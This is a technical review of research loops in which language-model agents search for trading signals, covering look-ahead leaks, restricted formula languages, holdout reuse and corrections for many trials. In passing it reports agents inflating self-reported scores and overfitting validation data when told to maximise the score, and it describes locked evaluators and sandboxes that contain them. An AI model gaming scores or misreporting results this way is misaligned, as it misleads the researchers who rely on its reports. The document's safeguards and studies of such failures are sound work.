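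This format makes it harder to invent an explanation after seeing the score, but AQuA weakens that safeguard. Its backtesting step tries the signal in both the proposed and the opposite direction, and keeps whichever gives the cleaner result. A hypothesis that predicts falling prices can therefore be kept because prices rose. The formula may still be useful, but its success no longer supports the stated mechanism, and testing both directions gives the loop two chances to find a good result.

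### The leak that led to the fixed language

Guo and colleagues adopted these restrictions after a reviewing agent approved a feature that divided the volume traded so far by the current day's total. Suppose a stock has traded 2 million shares by 11:00. If the afternoon is quiet and the day's total reaches 5 million, the 11:00 ratio is 0.4. If news breaks at 14:00 and the total reaches 20 million, the 11:00 ratio is 0.1. The feature therefore contains information about the afternoon. Dividing by the average daily volume of the previous 20 days, say 8 million, gives 0.25 in both cases.

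The reviewer missed this even though its task was to check this kind of timing before any training began. The same mistake appeared in another version of the model, which summarised the whole current day and used the summary at midday.

The paper's appendix describes only this failure, not how many other errors the reviewer caught. A model's approval is therefore no guarantee, but such reviews may still be useful. Guo and colleagues also report that the feature's high held-out score did not hold up after "a clean re-split of the evaluation window", which is puzzling because the leak should raise the score on any split. The new split may also have changed how the feature was computed.

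In the current system the agent cannot express the faulty ratio, because every time-series operator uses data only up to the current moment. This protection works only if the raw fields contain no future data. If someone added a daily volume field to minute-by-minute data and filled it with each day's final total, any formula could read that total before the day ended.

### What the restrictions do not cover

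The restrictions apply only to the agent, not to the people who run it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the isolation of AQuA's test window (2021 to 2025) depends on "operator discipline" and describe it as something to audit over a run.

Their trading results show why this matters. To turn the stock model's predictions into a portfolio, the researchers removed differences between sectors, then adjusted position sizes for recent volatility. They report a held-out Sharpe ratio of 2.15 after the first step and 2.50 after the second, and present both as steps that "lift the held-out Sharpe".

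If the researchers chose both steps before opening the test window, these figures measure each step's effect. If they instead kept the steps because the held-out ratio rose, they used the test window to help design the strategy, and 2.50 is partly a result of selection. The paper does not make clear which happened. It states that AQuA scores the test window once, after the configuration is frozen, but that can hardly describe a comparison of several portfolios on the same window.

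A stricter test, which set every model and strategy parameter using only earlier data, gave a Sharpe ratio of about 2.0. The test removes hindsight from the parameters but not from the decision to use these two steps. Both steps are common in the industry, so choosing them probably inflated the ratio only modestly. Including the portfolio rules in the frozen specification would have removed this uncertainty.

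### Getting usable proposals

A restricted language is useful only if the agent can write in it. In Gencay's system, the agent builds a strategy through tool calls, each adding one part, such as a feature, a calculation or a portfolio rule. The system checks each call immediately and, if a call is invalid, returns an error message the agent can use to correct it. The deliberately leaky feature from Gencay's experiment is in the same registry, but the agent cannot select it through its tools.

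| Method | Valid strategies |
|---|---|
| Complete strategy written in one piece, no checks along the way | 0 of 60 |
| Tool calls with immediate checks, GPT-4.1 | 99 of 100 |
| Tool calls with immediate checks, Claude Sonnet 5 | 80 of 100 |

All 60 failures without checks involved invalid feature names or parameters. Of Sonnet's 20 failures, 16 used the same feature role twice and four contained no strategy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks, because the tools also show the model each feature's exact parameters. A model that has to guess the names might fail every time for that reason alone. A valid strategy can also perform poorly, since the best of GPT-4.1's strategies was the one that collapsed on held-out data.

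Bai and Bian found a similar pattern when a search program made small random edits to formulas. Only 27 percent of the edited formulas could be scored when the program edited free text, compared with 36 percent when it followed grammatical rules and 98 percent when it used the full compiler. A rate near 100 percent is almost guaranteed with the compiler, because it tests each edit before the search can use it. The practical gain is that the search tests more distinct ideas. Over 300 steps, the average number of distinct valid formulas rose from 7 with free text to 205 with the compiler.

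Zhang switched to declarations for a different reason. In an earlier version of the loop, the language model returned a Python program, which Zhang had to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that removed passwords and blocked many software functions. Zhang also had to record a fingerprint of the evaluator to detect changes to it. Even with these safeguards, a program could describe trades that the evaluator was not designed to handle.

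The model now returns only a hypothesis and a rationale. The hypothesis specifies a time of day to enter the trade, a condition built from approved observations such as the return since the market opened, and one of two types of options trade. The loop rejects anything else before evaluating it. Trusted code does all the calculations, so there is no model-written program to isolate, and the evaluator can price every hypothesis the language permits.

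### The cost of a smaller search space

A fixed language excludes good ideas along with bad ones. Zhang notes that nobody can test a hypothesis outside the loop's vocabulary until someone extends the trusted code.

Bai and Bian tried to measure the loss by comparing formulas that a language model wrote freely with formulas that their compiler-guided search found by editing existing ones. They combined the selected formulas in each set, then divided the combination's average daily rank correlation with later returns by the standard deviation of that correlation. The ratio was 0.32 to 0.34 for the language model's formulas and 0.24 to 0.28 for the edited ones. The edited formulas were also much more alike, equivalent to between one and two independent signals, compared with five to nine for the language model's.

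Combining the two sources improved on the language model alone by about 0.04 at the two larger budgets. Each budget had only three runs. The lack of variety may be due to searching by small edits rather than to the restricted language itself, so these results do not show how a language model would do if it proposed ideas directly in that language.

A small vocabulary can still express complicated strategies. Gencay used a network of 84 calculations to reproduce a human trader's system, which had separate rules for entering and leaving positions. The network's entry and exit conditions matched those of a reference version on every date. This was possible because someone had already written a component that tracks whether the strategy holds a position.

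### Trust in the operators and the data

The induction argument holds only if every operator works as described. If someone programs a 20-day average with a centred window, every formula that uses it will leak, even though the language appears to prevent leaks. But there are far fewer operators than formulas. *CosmosAlpha* (2026), a system in which a language model searches for trading signals, has 26 operators and nine market fields, and the return to be predicted is never an input. A researcher could apply the two-run test once to each operator, using many more dates and changes than would be practical for every candidate formula.

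People outside the loop should also control additions to the registry. If the agent can write a new operator when its search stalls, it is writing unrestricted code again, and any mistake in that operator will affect every later formula that uses it.

The argument also requires correctly dated raw data. Bai and Bian state that their guarantee depends on source timestamps, revisions, lists of index members and the treatment of corporate actions, such as share splits. *Adjustment-Anchor Dependence in Formulaic Alpha Languages* (Tu, Xiang and Huang, 2026) shows that corporate actions can leak future information even when every operator is correct.

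Suppose a stock closes at 100 on 3 March 2015 and in 2020 the company splits each share into two. To avoid an artificial 50 percent drop in the price history, many databases halve all earlier prices, so the close for 3 March 2015 becomes 50. A formula that ranks stocks by price on that day now depends on a split five years later. Companies often split their shares after a long rise, so a low stored price can be a sign of later success. The adjustment doesn't change ratios between earlier prices. If the stock closed at 80 a month earlier, both 100/80 and 50/40 equal 1.25.

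A checker like Fonseca's would accept the halved price if its recorded availability date is 3 March 2015. Tu and colleagues instead track how multiplying all of a stock's prices by a constant and dividing its volumes by the same constant affects each expression. They accept a formula only if its value stays the same. AQuA's example passes because returns are ratios and rescaling volume does not affect a correlation, but a ranking by price fails because its value changes with the prices.

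One study tested formulas that five published methods had found in Chinese stock data, measuring performance as the average correlation between a formula's scores and returns over the next 20 days. The correlation was 0.005 higher on prices adjusted for later events than on prices adjusted only up to a cutoff, a difference of about 14 percent of the total correlation. For formulas that passed the check, the average change was −0.001. Restricting the search to such formulas did not detectably reduce performance, but the experiment could reliably detect only losses of about 0.017 or more, almost half of the typical correlation of 0.03 to 0.04.

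Bai and Bian's tests used prices of this kind from BaoStock, a Chinese data provider, and the longer version of their dataset contained only current index members. Their compiler could therefore accept every formula as free of look-ahead even though the data contained information from the future.

Even a small data error can change which formulas a search returns. Tu and colleagues found a wrongly listed index member in public datasets for Qlib, an open-source platform for quantitative research. The error affected at most 0.1 percent of the daily stock records used in their search, yet correcting it changed the results. Some of the change came from the search's instability, since tiny random changes to the data also altered the results, but errors of this type had two to three times as large an effect. Rescoring the old formulas on corrected data understated the problem, because the error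 had already influenced which formulas the search kept.

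## Splitting the data and controlling what the holdout reveals

A locked evaluator stops an agent from changing its scores, but an agent that receives enough scores can still fit data it has never read, because each score depends on that data. The researcher therefore has to decide which sample each score comes from and how much of the score the agent sees.

### Dividing the sample

For market data, the samples should follow one another in time, as they do in the running example. Random assignment, which is often used in machine learning and works for unrelated photographs, would scatter the holdout among the discovery days. A five-day return starting on Monday shares four days with one starting on Tuesday, so tuning on one partly tunes on the other.

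A smaller overlap remains at the boundaries. If a formula predicts returns over the next 20 days, its score for the last trading day of 2021 depends on prices from January 2022. The researcher should then leave the last 20 days of 2021 out of the validation sample.

The search and the final selection also need separate data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that compete in machine-learning contests. The agents train models on 80 percent of the labelled data. Scores on another 10 percent, whose labels the agents never see, guide the search. After the search ends, scores on the last 10 percent determine the final submission. A separate program computes every score, because agents that report their own results can inflate them.

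### How feedback wears out a holdout

Suppose the agent in the running example can test as many candidate rules as it likes on the 1,000 holdout days, but learns only whether each rule was right on more than half of them. Each rule predicts whether the market will rise or fall each day, and every prediction is made at random, with even odds. The agent submits 500 rules, reverses the ones that were not right on more than half of the days, and then predicts each day by a majority vote of all 500. The vote is right on about 71 percent of the holdout days, but on new days it will be right only half the time.

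The figure follows from three steps, with k rules and n days:

1. The number of days on which a random rule is right has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. A normal variable lies on average √(2/π) standard deviations from its mean. Once the agent has reversed the losers, the average rule is therefore right on a fraction p = 1/2 + 1/√(2πn) of the days, which is 51.3 percent for n = 1,000.
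2. On any one holdout day, each rule is right with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct votes has a mean of kp and a standard deviation of about √k/2.
3. The majority is right when there are more than k/2 correct votes. The mean exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn), which is √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations.

The apparent accuracy is therefore

accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For k = 500 and n = 1,000, this is Φ(0.564), or 71 percent. If the market moved by the same amount every day, trading on the vote would show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 7.5.

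If the researcher instead writes down 500 random rules in advance and reports the best, that rule's accuracy should be about 55 percent. Each rule's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and the best of 500 should be about three standard deviations above 50 percent.

| Rules tested on 1,000 days | Best rule from a fixed list | Majority vote built from feedback |
|---|---|---|
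| 10 | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| 500 | 54.8% | 71.4% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% |

The error from a fixed list grows roughly with √(ln k/n), and the error from the vote with √(k/n). A fixed list would need more than 10⁴⁰ random rules before we could expect the best one to reach 71 percent. The vote is in effect a 501st rule that depends on the answers to the first 500. A statistical correction for 501 tests doesn't cover it, because the correction assumes that no rule depends on earlier answers.

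*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes nearly the same procedure as an attack on machine-learning contest leaderboards. Few researchers would do this on purpose, but many combine signals that each did slightly better than chance, which has the same effect if they chose those signals partly by using the holdout.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who uses the holdout to select variables. The analyst had 10,000 random variables, with 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 in the holdout. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the outcome was large enough and had the same sign in both samples, then combined the 500 strongest. The combination appeared to be right more than 63 percent of the time on both samples, but its true accuracy was 50 percent. Agreement between two samples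 is therefore weak evidence if the analyst used both to choose the result.

### Using the holdout once

The simplest remedy is to open the holdout only after the search:

1. Before the search, fix the holdout period, the test and the pass mark.
2. Search using only the discovery and validation samples.
3. Freeze one candidate, including its code and trading rules.
4. Record that the holdout is about to be opened, then score the candidate once.
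5. Report the result, and don't test a revised version on the same data.

Because the holdout played no part in choosing the candidate, an ordinary confidence interval for the candidate's performance is valid. A researcher who freezes three candidates instead of one can divide the permitted error rate by three. But if the test fails, the researcher cannot try again on the same data.

### The reusable holdout

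Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that can answer many questions from one holdout. Each question asks for the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of days on which a rule is right. The researcher sets a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Add random noise to T to get a working threshold.
2. For each question, compute the average on the discovery sample and on the holdout.
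3. If the two differ by less than the working threshold plus fresh noise, return the discovery average.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout average plus noise, reduce B by one and draw a new working threshold.
5. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

With a threshold of 4 percentage points, and ignoring the noise, the agent receives the answer 56 percent for a rule that is right on 56 percent of discovery days and 54 percent of holdout days. It learns only that the two figures are close. For a rule that is right on 58 percent of discovery days and 50 percent of holdout days, it receives an answer near 50 percent, which uses up one unit of the budget.

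Thresholdout keeps the majority vote from overfitting the holdout. Most of the 500 random rules score about the same on both samples, so the agent receives discovery averages and fits the discovery sample instead. Its vote is right on about 64 percent of the 2,500 discovery days and 50 percent of the holdout days, and Thresholdout reveals this difference. About 16 of the 500 rules would cross the threshold by chance, so the budget must allow for them.

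Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value as long as fewer than B questions have clearly misleading discovery averages. The number of questions m can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of misleading ones can grow only about quadratically. The simpler of their two sufficient conditions works out, for settings like those here, at

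n ≥ 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β)/τ²

For 100 questions, an error of at most 10 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, the proof requires about 1.4 million days of holdout data for each unit of budget, while the running example has 1,000. The proof's settings may be far more cautious than practice requires. With a lower threshold and less noise, Thresholdout prevented overfitting in the simulation with 10,000 examples. In a second simulation, where 20 of the variables were informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. For a holdout of a few years, the algorithm is a sensible precaution, but the proof provides no useful guarantee.

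SparseValidate, a simpler algorithm from the same paper, gives only yes-or-no answers and limits how many can be the rarer kind. It works for Sharpe ratios even though they are not averages of numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent asks whether each of up to 100 candidates passes on the holdout, and the process stops at the first "yes". Every earlier answer is "no", so the researcher could have worked out candidate 37 in advance by giving the agent 36 "no" answers. The candidates therefore form a fixed list, and an ordinary correction for 100 tests is valid. To keep the chance of passing any worthless candidate at 5 percent, the pass mark over four years must rise from a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8 for one test to about 1.6.

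### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, reveals a score only when a candidate clearly beats the best so far:

1. Choose a step size η.
2. Compute each new candidate's error rate on the holdout.
3. If it is lower than the best released rate by more than η, release it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, release the previous best again.

If the step is 2 percentage points and the best error rate so far is 48 percent, a candidate with an error rate of 47 percent gets the answer "48", and one with 45.6 percent gets "46". The majority vote gets little information from these answers, because each new record is harder to beat. Even without a minimum step, only about seven of 500 random rules would set a record.

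The guarantee covers only the best released score. After k submissions scored on a holdout of n examples, that score is within about (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the lowest true error rate among them, up to a constant factor, however the agent chooses its candidates. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that replaces the preset step size with a requirement that each improvement be at least one standard error. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real contest, the ranking hardly changed.

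For the running example, the theorem allows an error of about 33 percentage points after 100 submissions, even with the best choice of step. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, get a tighter bound by returning one bit, "improved" or "not improved". They count the number N of possible sequences of answers and show that the error is at most

√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

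with probability 1 − δ. For 100 submissions and at most seven improvements, and with a 5 percent error rate shared among the seven, the bound runs from 5.3 points at the first improvement to 11.5 at the seventh.

That is still too wide to confirm a realistic signal. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 is right on only about 53 percent of days if its gains and losses are equal in size.

### Dependent and changing data

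The guarantees for Thresholdout and the Ladder assume that every day is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Market data meet neither condition. If a formula predicts returns over 20 days, the 1,000 holdout days contain only 50 non-overlapping periods. The standard error of its hit rate could then be as high as 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for independent days.

Thresholdout's proof relies on differential privacy, which limits how much changing one observation can affect the answers. A parameter ε sets the limit, and smaller values are stricter. For independent data, ε can be about as large as the permitted error τ. Dwork and colleagues also prove a bound for dependent data, but it requires ε to be about τ², which is a tenth of τ when τ is 0.1.

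Market changes cause another problem for Thresholdout, which treats any large difference between the two samples as overfitting. A signal that worked until 2019 and then faded, perhaps because other investors had found it, would use up the budget just as one that had worked only by chance would.

A single test after the search needs weaker assumptions, and so does the version of SparseValidate that stops at the first "yes". Both require only a test that is valid for one fixed candidate, and that test can allow for dependence, for example by resampling whole weeks instead of days. No method can ensure that 2026 will resemble 2022 to 2025. For market research, using the holdout only once is the better rule, and the one-bit Ladder is a reasonable way to report validation results to the agent.

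### Why machine-learning test sets lasted longer than expected

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, apparently with little harm. Bertran and colleagues recount two studies from 2019. In one, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models were less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones. In the other, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 contests on the platform Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

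Recent results on agents are similar. Bertran and colleagues had Claude-based agents improve models on eight datasets, sometimes over several hundred rounds. The agents saw validation scores but not the validation data, and performance on a separate holdout closely tracked those scores. Replacing the scores with the one-bit Ladder did not make the final models worse.

The researchers attribute this to successful methods being simple. They summarised each improved method in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but no validation feedback. The new agent came within 5 percent of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A method that fits into 32 tokens cannot contain much detail about particular validation examples.

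The result changed when agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the holdout result. New agents working from 128-token summaries failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, and also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents' medal rates were 9 to 13 percentage points higher when the researchers chose the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. This comparison exaggerates the damage from overfitting, because choosing by test score also favours submissions that scored well by luck. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that noisy evaluation, rather than memorised data, caused the "overfitting" reported earlier.

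That conclusion is less reassuring in finance, where noise is the main problem. An image classifier with 90 percent accuracy has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points on 5,000 images. For a trading signal tested on 1,000 days, the standard error is 1.6 points, and a good signal may improve accuracy by only 3 points. A short description is no protection either, since almost every trading formula is short. Identifying one formula among 500 takes nine bits, yet the best of 500 worthless formulas should show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 over four years.

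### A staged design with one final test

Zhang's loop enforces the single use in software. Each search campaign goes through these stages:

1. **Freeze the contract.** Before the first result, the program records digital fingerprints of the data files, the evaluator, the permitted vocabulary, the costs, the trial budget and the selection gates. Changing any of them starts a new campaign.
2. **Screen the proposals.** The program refuses duplicates and near-duplicates, such as an old idea with one number changed. It also admits at most two candidates from any family of ideas. A budget of 50 trials therefore buys 50 distinct ideas.
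3. **Search the discovery sample.** A candidate must pass every gate. These include a profit after costs, a profit at higher costs, and a positive lower bound on profit when the program resamples whole weeks. An excellent result on one gate cannot make up for a failure on another.
4. **Freeze a shortlist.** The program ranks the candidates that passed by their weakest result and keeps at most three, preferring ones that differ from each other.
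5. **Validate the shortlist.** No other candidate gets a validation score. The program divides the 5 percent error rate by the number of candidates on the list.
6. **Write a receipt, then open the holdout.** The search program stops before this stage and cannot open the holdout itself. A permanent receipt must exist before anyone can read the data, and a crash after that point still counts as the one permitted use.

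The best example is the Nasdaq-100 options rule whose score collapsed on its holdout. The rule sold put spreads, which pay the seller a premium for taking on the risk of a limited loss if the price falls. It traded only on Mondays and Tuesdays, and only when the premium exceeded 10 percent of the gap between the spread's two strike prices.

| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
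| Period | January 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | February to August 2026 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Average profit per trade, as a share of the gap | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

The rule passed every gate on the discovery and validation data. On the holdout, it passed eight of the nine gates and made a small profit, but it lost money in one half of the period, and Zhang rejected it. A loop that accepted any rule with a validation Sharpe ratio above 3 would have kept it.

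These scores aren't enough to conclude that the rule was worthless. Validation and holdout each lasted only about half a year, so the drop from 3.34 to 0.26 is about one and a half times its standard error. The rule also came from the language model's thirteenth run. If the earlier runs used the same periods, the first two scores were the best from more trials than that run alone included.

The test nearly failed because the rule's frozen specification had been saved in a temporary folder and was missing when Zhang asked for the holdout. Before opening the holdout, Zhang reconstructed the specification and confirmed that it reproduced the recorded discovery Sharpe ratio to six decimal places. The loop now stores the specification with its log.

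A receipt also cannot ensure that opening the holdout is worthwhile. Under time pressure, Zhang used up a holdout on an index-options rule with trading costs measured on a single night, and the rule failed. In a campaign on technical-analysis rules, every candidate had already lost money on validation, so Zhang left the holdout unread for later use.

### Indirect routes back to the agent

Even if the agent never reads the holdout, people can pass information about it to the agent. Zhang's loop marks the Nasdaq holdout as used for that one rule. But Zhang now knows that selling those spreads did poorly from February to August 2026, and can hardly avoid using that knowledge when designing the next options campaign. In the running example, a researcher who sees the finalist fail might tell the agent to "look for signals that trade less", an instruction prompted by the holdout even though it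 contains no data.

Restarting a project has the same effect, even if each attempt opens the holdout only once. A similar problem arises in contests when one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Each period of data should therefore have a register of holdout uses that covers every project that touches it.

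Memory shared between runs can leak holdout results without any human involvement. Guo and colleagues' crypto system, for example, stores its findings and uses them in later runs. If such a store includes the note "failed the final test", that information carries over to the next run. Keeping only the candidates that passed also reveals holdout results. Once someone has opened the holdout, later runs should either start from a copy of the memory saved before that date or use a new holdout.

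Validation scores are the most common route for leakage, because many systems, including Guo and colleagues', show them to the agent by design. The crypto system's headline result, a correlation of about 0.19 between the combined signal and later returns, also comes from validation data. The search ranked its candidates by validation score, so selection may account for part of that correlation.

A short validation sample also becomes unreliable after relatively few queries. The running example has 500 validation days, and by the formula above, 100 one-bit answers can raise a worthless majority vote to 64 percent accuracy on those days. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, tracks this problem by subtracting the improvement on test data from the improvement on validation data. A positive gap suggests that the agent has overfitted the validation feedback, although in finance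 a change in the market can also produce one.

### What a rising success rate shows

In *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a research loop without a holdout, and its proposals appeared to improve with experience. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, combined 66 accounting variables into formulas that might predict US stock returns. It worked on eight pairs of themes, such as profitability and investment, and made five proposals per pair in each of seven generations. After each generation it received the t-statistics, Sharpe ratios and portfolio returns of all its earlier proposals for that pair. A proposal counted as a success if its t-statistic exceeded 1.96 in the predicted direction.

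| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 44% | 36% | 50% | 55% | 75% | 78% | 70% |

Every score came from the same data, covering 1963 to 2024. Even generation 0 received feedback, because its prompt included the best results of an earlier search on that data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is an in-sample search. They chose not to split the data because they wanted to study the discovery process.

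The success rate could have risen because the agent learned something lasting about stock returns, or because it proposed variants of signals that had passed by luck. Suppose a worthless signal reaches a t-statistic of 3 by luck. A variant whose returns have a 0.8 correlation with the original's should score about 2.4, and would pass the threshold 77 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues report that in later generations the agent often proposed variants of earlier successes. Of the 159 successful proposals, only 38 still added predictive power when the researchers tested them alongside the others for the same pair of themes.

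Combining earlier winners inflates scores in the same way as the majority vote. If three independent signals each reached a t-statistic of 2.5 by luck, an equal-weighted combination would score about 4.3. That exceeds 3.81, the hurdle Liu and colleagues calculated with a standard correction for 365 tests. In the last generation, their agent combined two types of signal that had already done well, and the result was one of their strongest signals, with a t-statistic of 4.42. The correction doesn't account for this feedback, so the evidence for the 24 signals that cleared the hurdle is weaker than it seems.

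Luck is unlikely to explain all of the results. Many of the formulas resemble effects that were already published, although the earlier research used much of the same data. Only 8 of the 38 surviving formulas still earned a significant return after an adjustment for five well-known sources of stock returns, which suggests that the agent was mostly finding known effects in new forms.

The survivors were also weaker after 2000, with an average t-statistic of 3.01, compared with 4.64 before. The later period is shorter, but if the effect had stayed constant, that would have lowered the average only to about 3.8. Sixteen of the 38 were significant after 2010, but this is not a clean test because the agent's feedback included those years.

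Two more experiments would help explain the rise. In one, the agent would get feedback only on data from 1963 to 1999, and the researchers would score all seven generations on later data after the search ended. If the success rate also rose on the later data, that would be evidence that the agent had learned something lasting, though model memory could still inflate those results. In the other, the whole search would run on shuffled returns, where no formula can have real predictive power. Liu and colleagues shuffled returns only to retest the 38 finished signals, which cannot show how much the search itself raises the success rate.

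## Counting trials and discounting the best result

A researcher with no unused holdout, or only a short one, can still learn something from a discovery score by comparing it with what luck alone would produce after the same number of trials.

### The best of many worthless candidates

Suppose all 100 candidates in the running example are worthless and their returns are independent. Over the ten discovery years, each measured Sharpe ratio varies around zero with a standard error of 1/√10, or about 0.32. About 16 candidates should score more than one standard error above zero, and about two should score more than two above it. The agent reports only the best. Bailey and colleagues approximate the expected score of the best of N such candidates, in standard errors, as

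E_N ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. For N = 100, the two normal values are 2.33 and 2.68, and their weighted average is 2.53. Dividing this average by the square root of the number of years gives an annual Sharpe ratio.

| Independent worthless trials | Expected best, in standard errors | Annual Sharpe ratio on ten years | Annual Sharpe ratio on four years |
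|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| 300 | 2.90 | 0.92 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.03 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.22 | 1.93 |

The expected best result of N trials rises quickly, then slowly, roughly in line with √(2 ln N). Going from 1 trial to 100 raises it by 2.5 standard errors, while going from 100 to 300 adds less than 0.4. Leaving 10 of 100 trials out of the count therefore causes a negligible error, but reporting only one of the 100 causes a very large one.

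The same formula gives the minimum length of a backtest. To keep the expected best Sharpe ratio of 100 worthless candidates below 1, the data must cover 6.4 years (2.53²). For 300 candidates, the minimum is 8.4 years.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this expected maximum into a test that also allows for returns that don't follow a normal distribution:

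DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ SR + (g₄ − 1) SR²/4) ), with SR₀ = √V × E_N

- SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, here per day, and T is the number of days.
- N is the number of trials, and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. If all the candidates are worthless, V should be about 1/T.
- SR₀ is the threshold, the score that luck alone would be expected to produce.
- g₃ is the skewness of the winner's returns, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains.
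- g₄ is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme days are more frequent.

Suppose the loop's finalist has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.2 after 100 trials, and the annual ratios of all the trials have a standard deviation of 0.32. The threshold is 0.32 × 2.53, or about 0.80. Per day, the finalist's ratio is 0.0756 and the threshold is 0.0504, so with 2,500 days the numerator is about 1.26. If the skewness is −0.5 and the kurtosis is 8, the denominator is 1.02. The deflated Sharpe ratio is Φ(1.23), or 0.89, below the usual requirement of 0.95. With 300 trials it would be 0.81.

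The formula is undefined for a single pre-registered trial because it contains Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/1), which is minus infinity, and because one trial has no variance. Researchers set SR₀ to zero by convention, which is sensible because the expected value of one worthless score is zero. The finalist would then score 0.9999.

A requirement of 0.95 is much stricter than it sounds, because it puts the pass mark 1.64 standard errors above the threshold, which for 100 trials is about 4.2 standard errors above zero. The chance that any of 100 independent worthless candidates passes is about 0.15 percent. The Bonferroni correction, which divides a 5 percent error rate by the number of tests, requires 3.3 standard errors. In the running example that is an annual ratio of 1.04, so the finalist at 1.2 passes the Bonferroni test and fails the deflated one. Failing the deflated test is therefore weak evidence that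 a result was luck.

A score of 0.89 means that a strategy whose true ratio equalled the threshold would have had an 89 percent chance of showing a lower one. It is not the chance that the strategy is real. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors. The chance that a strategy is real also depends on how rare real strategies are. If 1 finalist in 20 is real, and a test passes half of the real ones and 5 percent of the worthless ones, about two thirds of the finalists that pass will be worthless.

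### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, check the selection process instead of the winner's score. They measure how often the best candidate on one half of the data turns out below average on the other half:

1. Put the daily returns of all N candidates in a table, with one row per day and one column per candidate.
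2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks. Sixteen blocks of the running example's discovery sample would each contain about 156 days.
3. Use half of the blocks for training and the other half for testing. Sixteen blocks allow 12,870 such splits.
4. In each split, find the candidate with the best score on the training half. Rank its score on the test half from 1 (worst) to N (best), and divide by N + 1 to get a relative rank ω.
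5. Compute λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the winner falls below the median.
6. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

If the winner on one training half ranks 70th of 100 on the test half, ω is 0.69 and λ is 0.81. If it ranks 30th, λ is −0.86. If the candidates are independent and worthless, the winner's rank on the test half is random, so the PBO averages about 0.5.

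Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on them, varying the entry day, holding period, stop loss and direction. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 55 percent. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best version's Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13 percent.

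The PBO can be low even if the chosen strategy makes no money, because it depends only on ranks. Suppose 99 candidates lose 5 percent a year after trading costs and one breaks even. The break-even candidate will rank first on almost every training half and again on the test half, so the PBO will be close to zero. The PBO can also be high when the chosen strategy makes money, because if all the candidates are equally good, the winner's rank on the test half is random.

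When earlier results guide a search, as they do in a research loop, Bailey and colleagues advise including only the search's final outcome in the table, not its intermediate steps. A loop of 100 rounds may then supply a single column, which leaves nothing to rank. A researcher could run the whole loop 50 times and compare the 50 finalists, but the scores that guided each run covered the whole discovery sample. Both halves of every split have then already influenced the finalists, so a formula that the agent refined by luck may do well on both, which would make the PBO too low.

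### Testing agents against their own trial counts

Gencay applied both measures to strategies that language models had found. The system recorded every distinct strategy it scored, and N was counted from that record. The agents searched US stock data for 2017 to 2021, and the held-out data covered 2022 to 2025. In the table, each benchmark has two deflated scores because Gencay tested it both as a single trial and against the 102 trials of the largest search.

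| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, design years | Deflated Sharpe ratio | PBO | Sharpe ratio, held-out years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted leak | 34.7 | 1.00 | passes | 51.5 |
| Best of 102 trials, GPT-4.1 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
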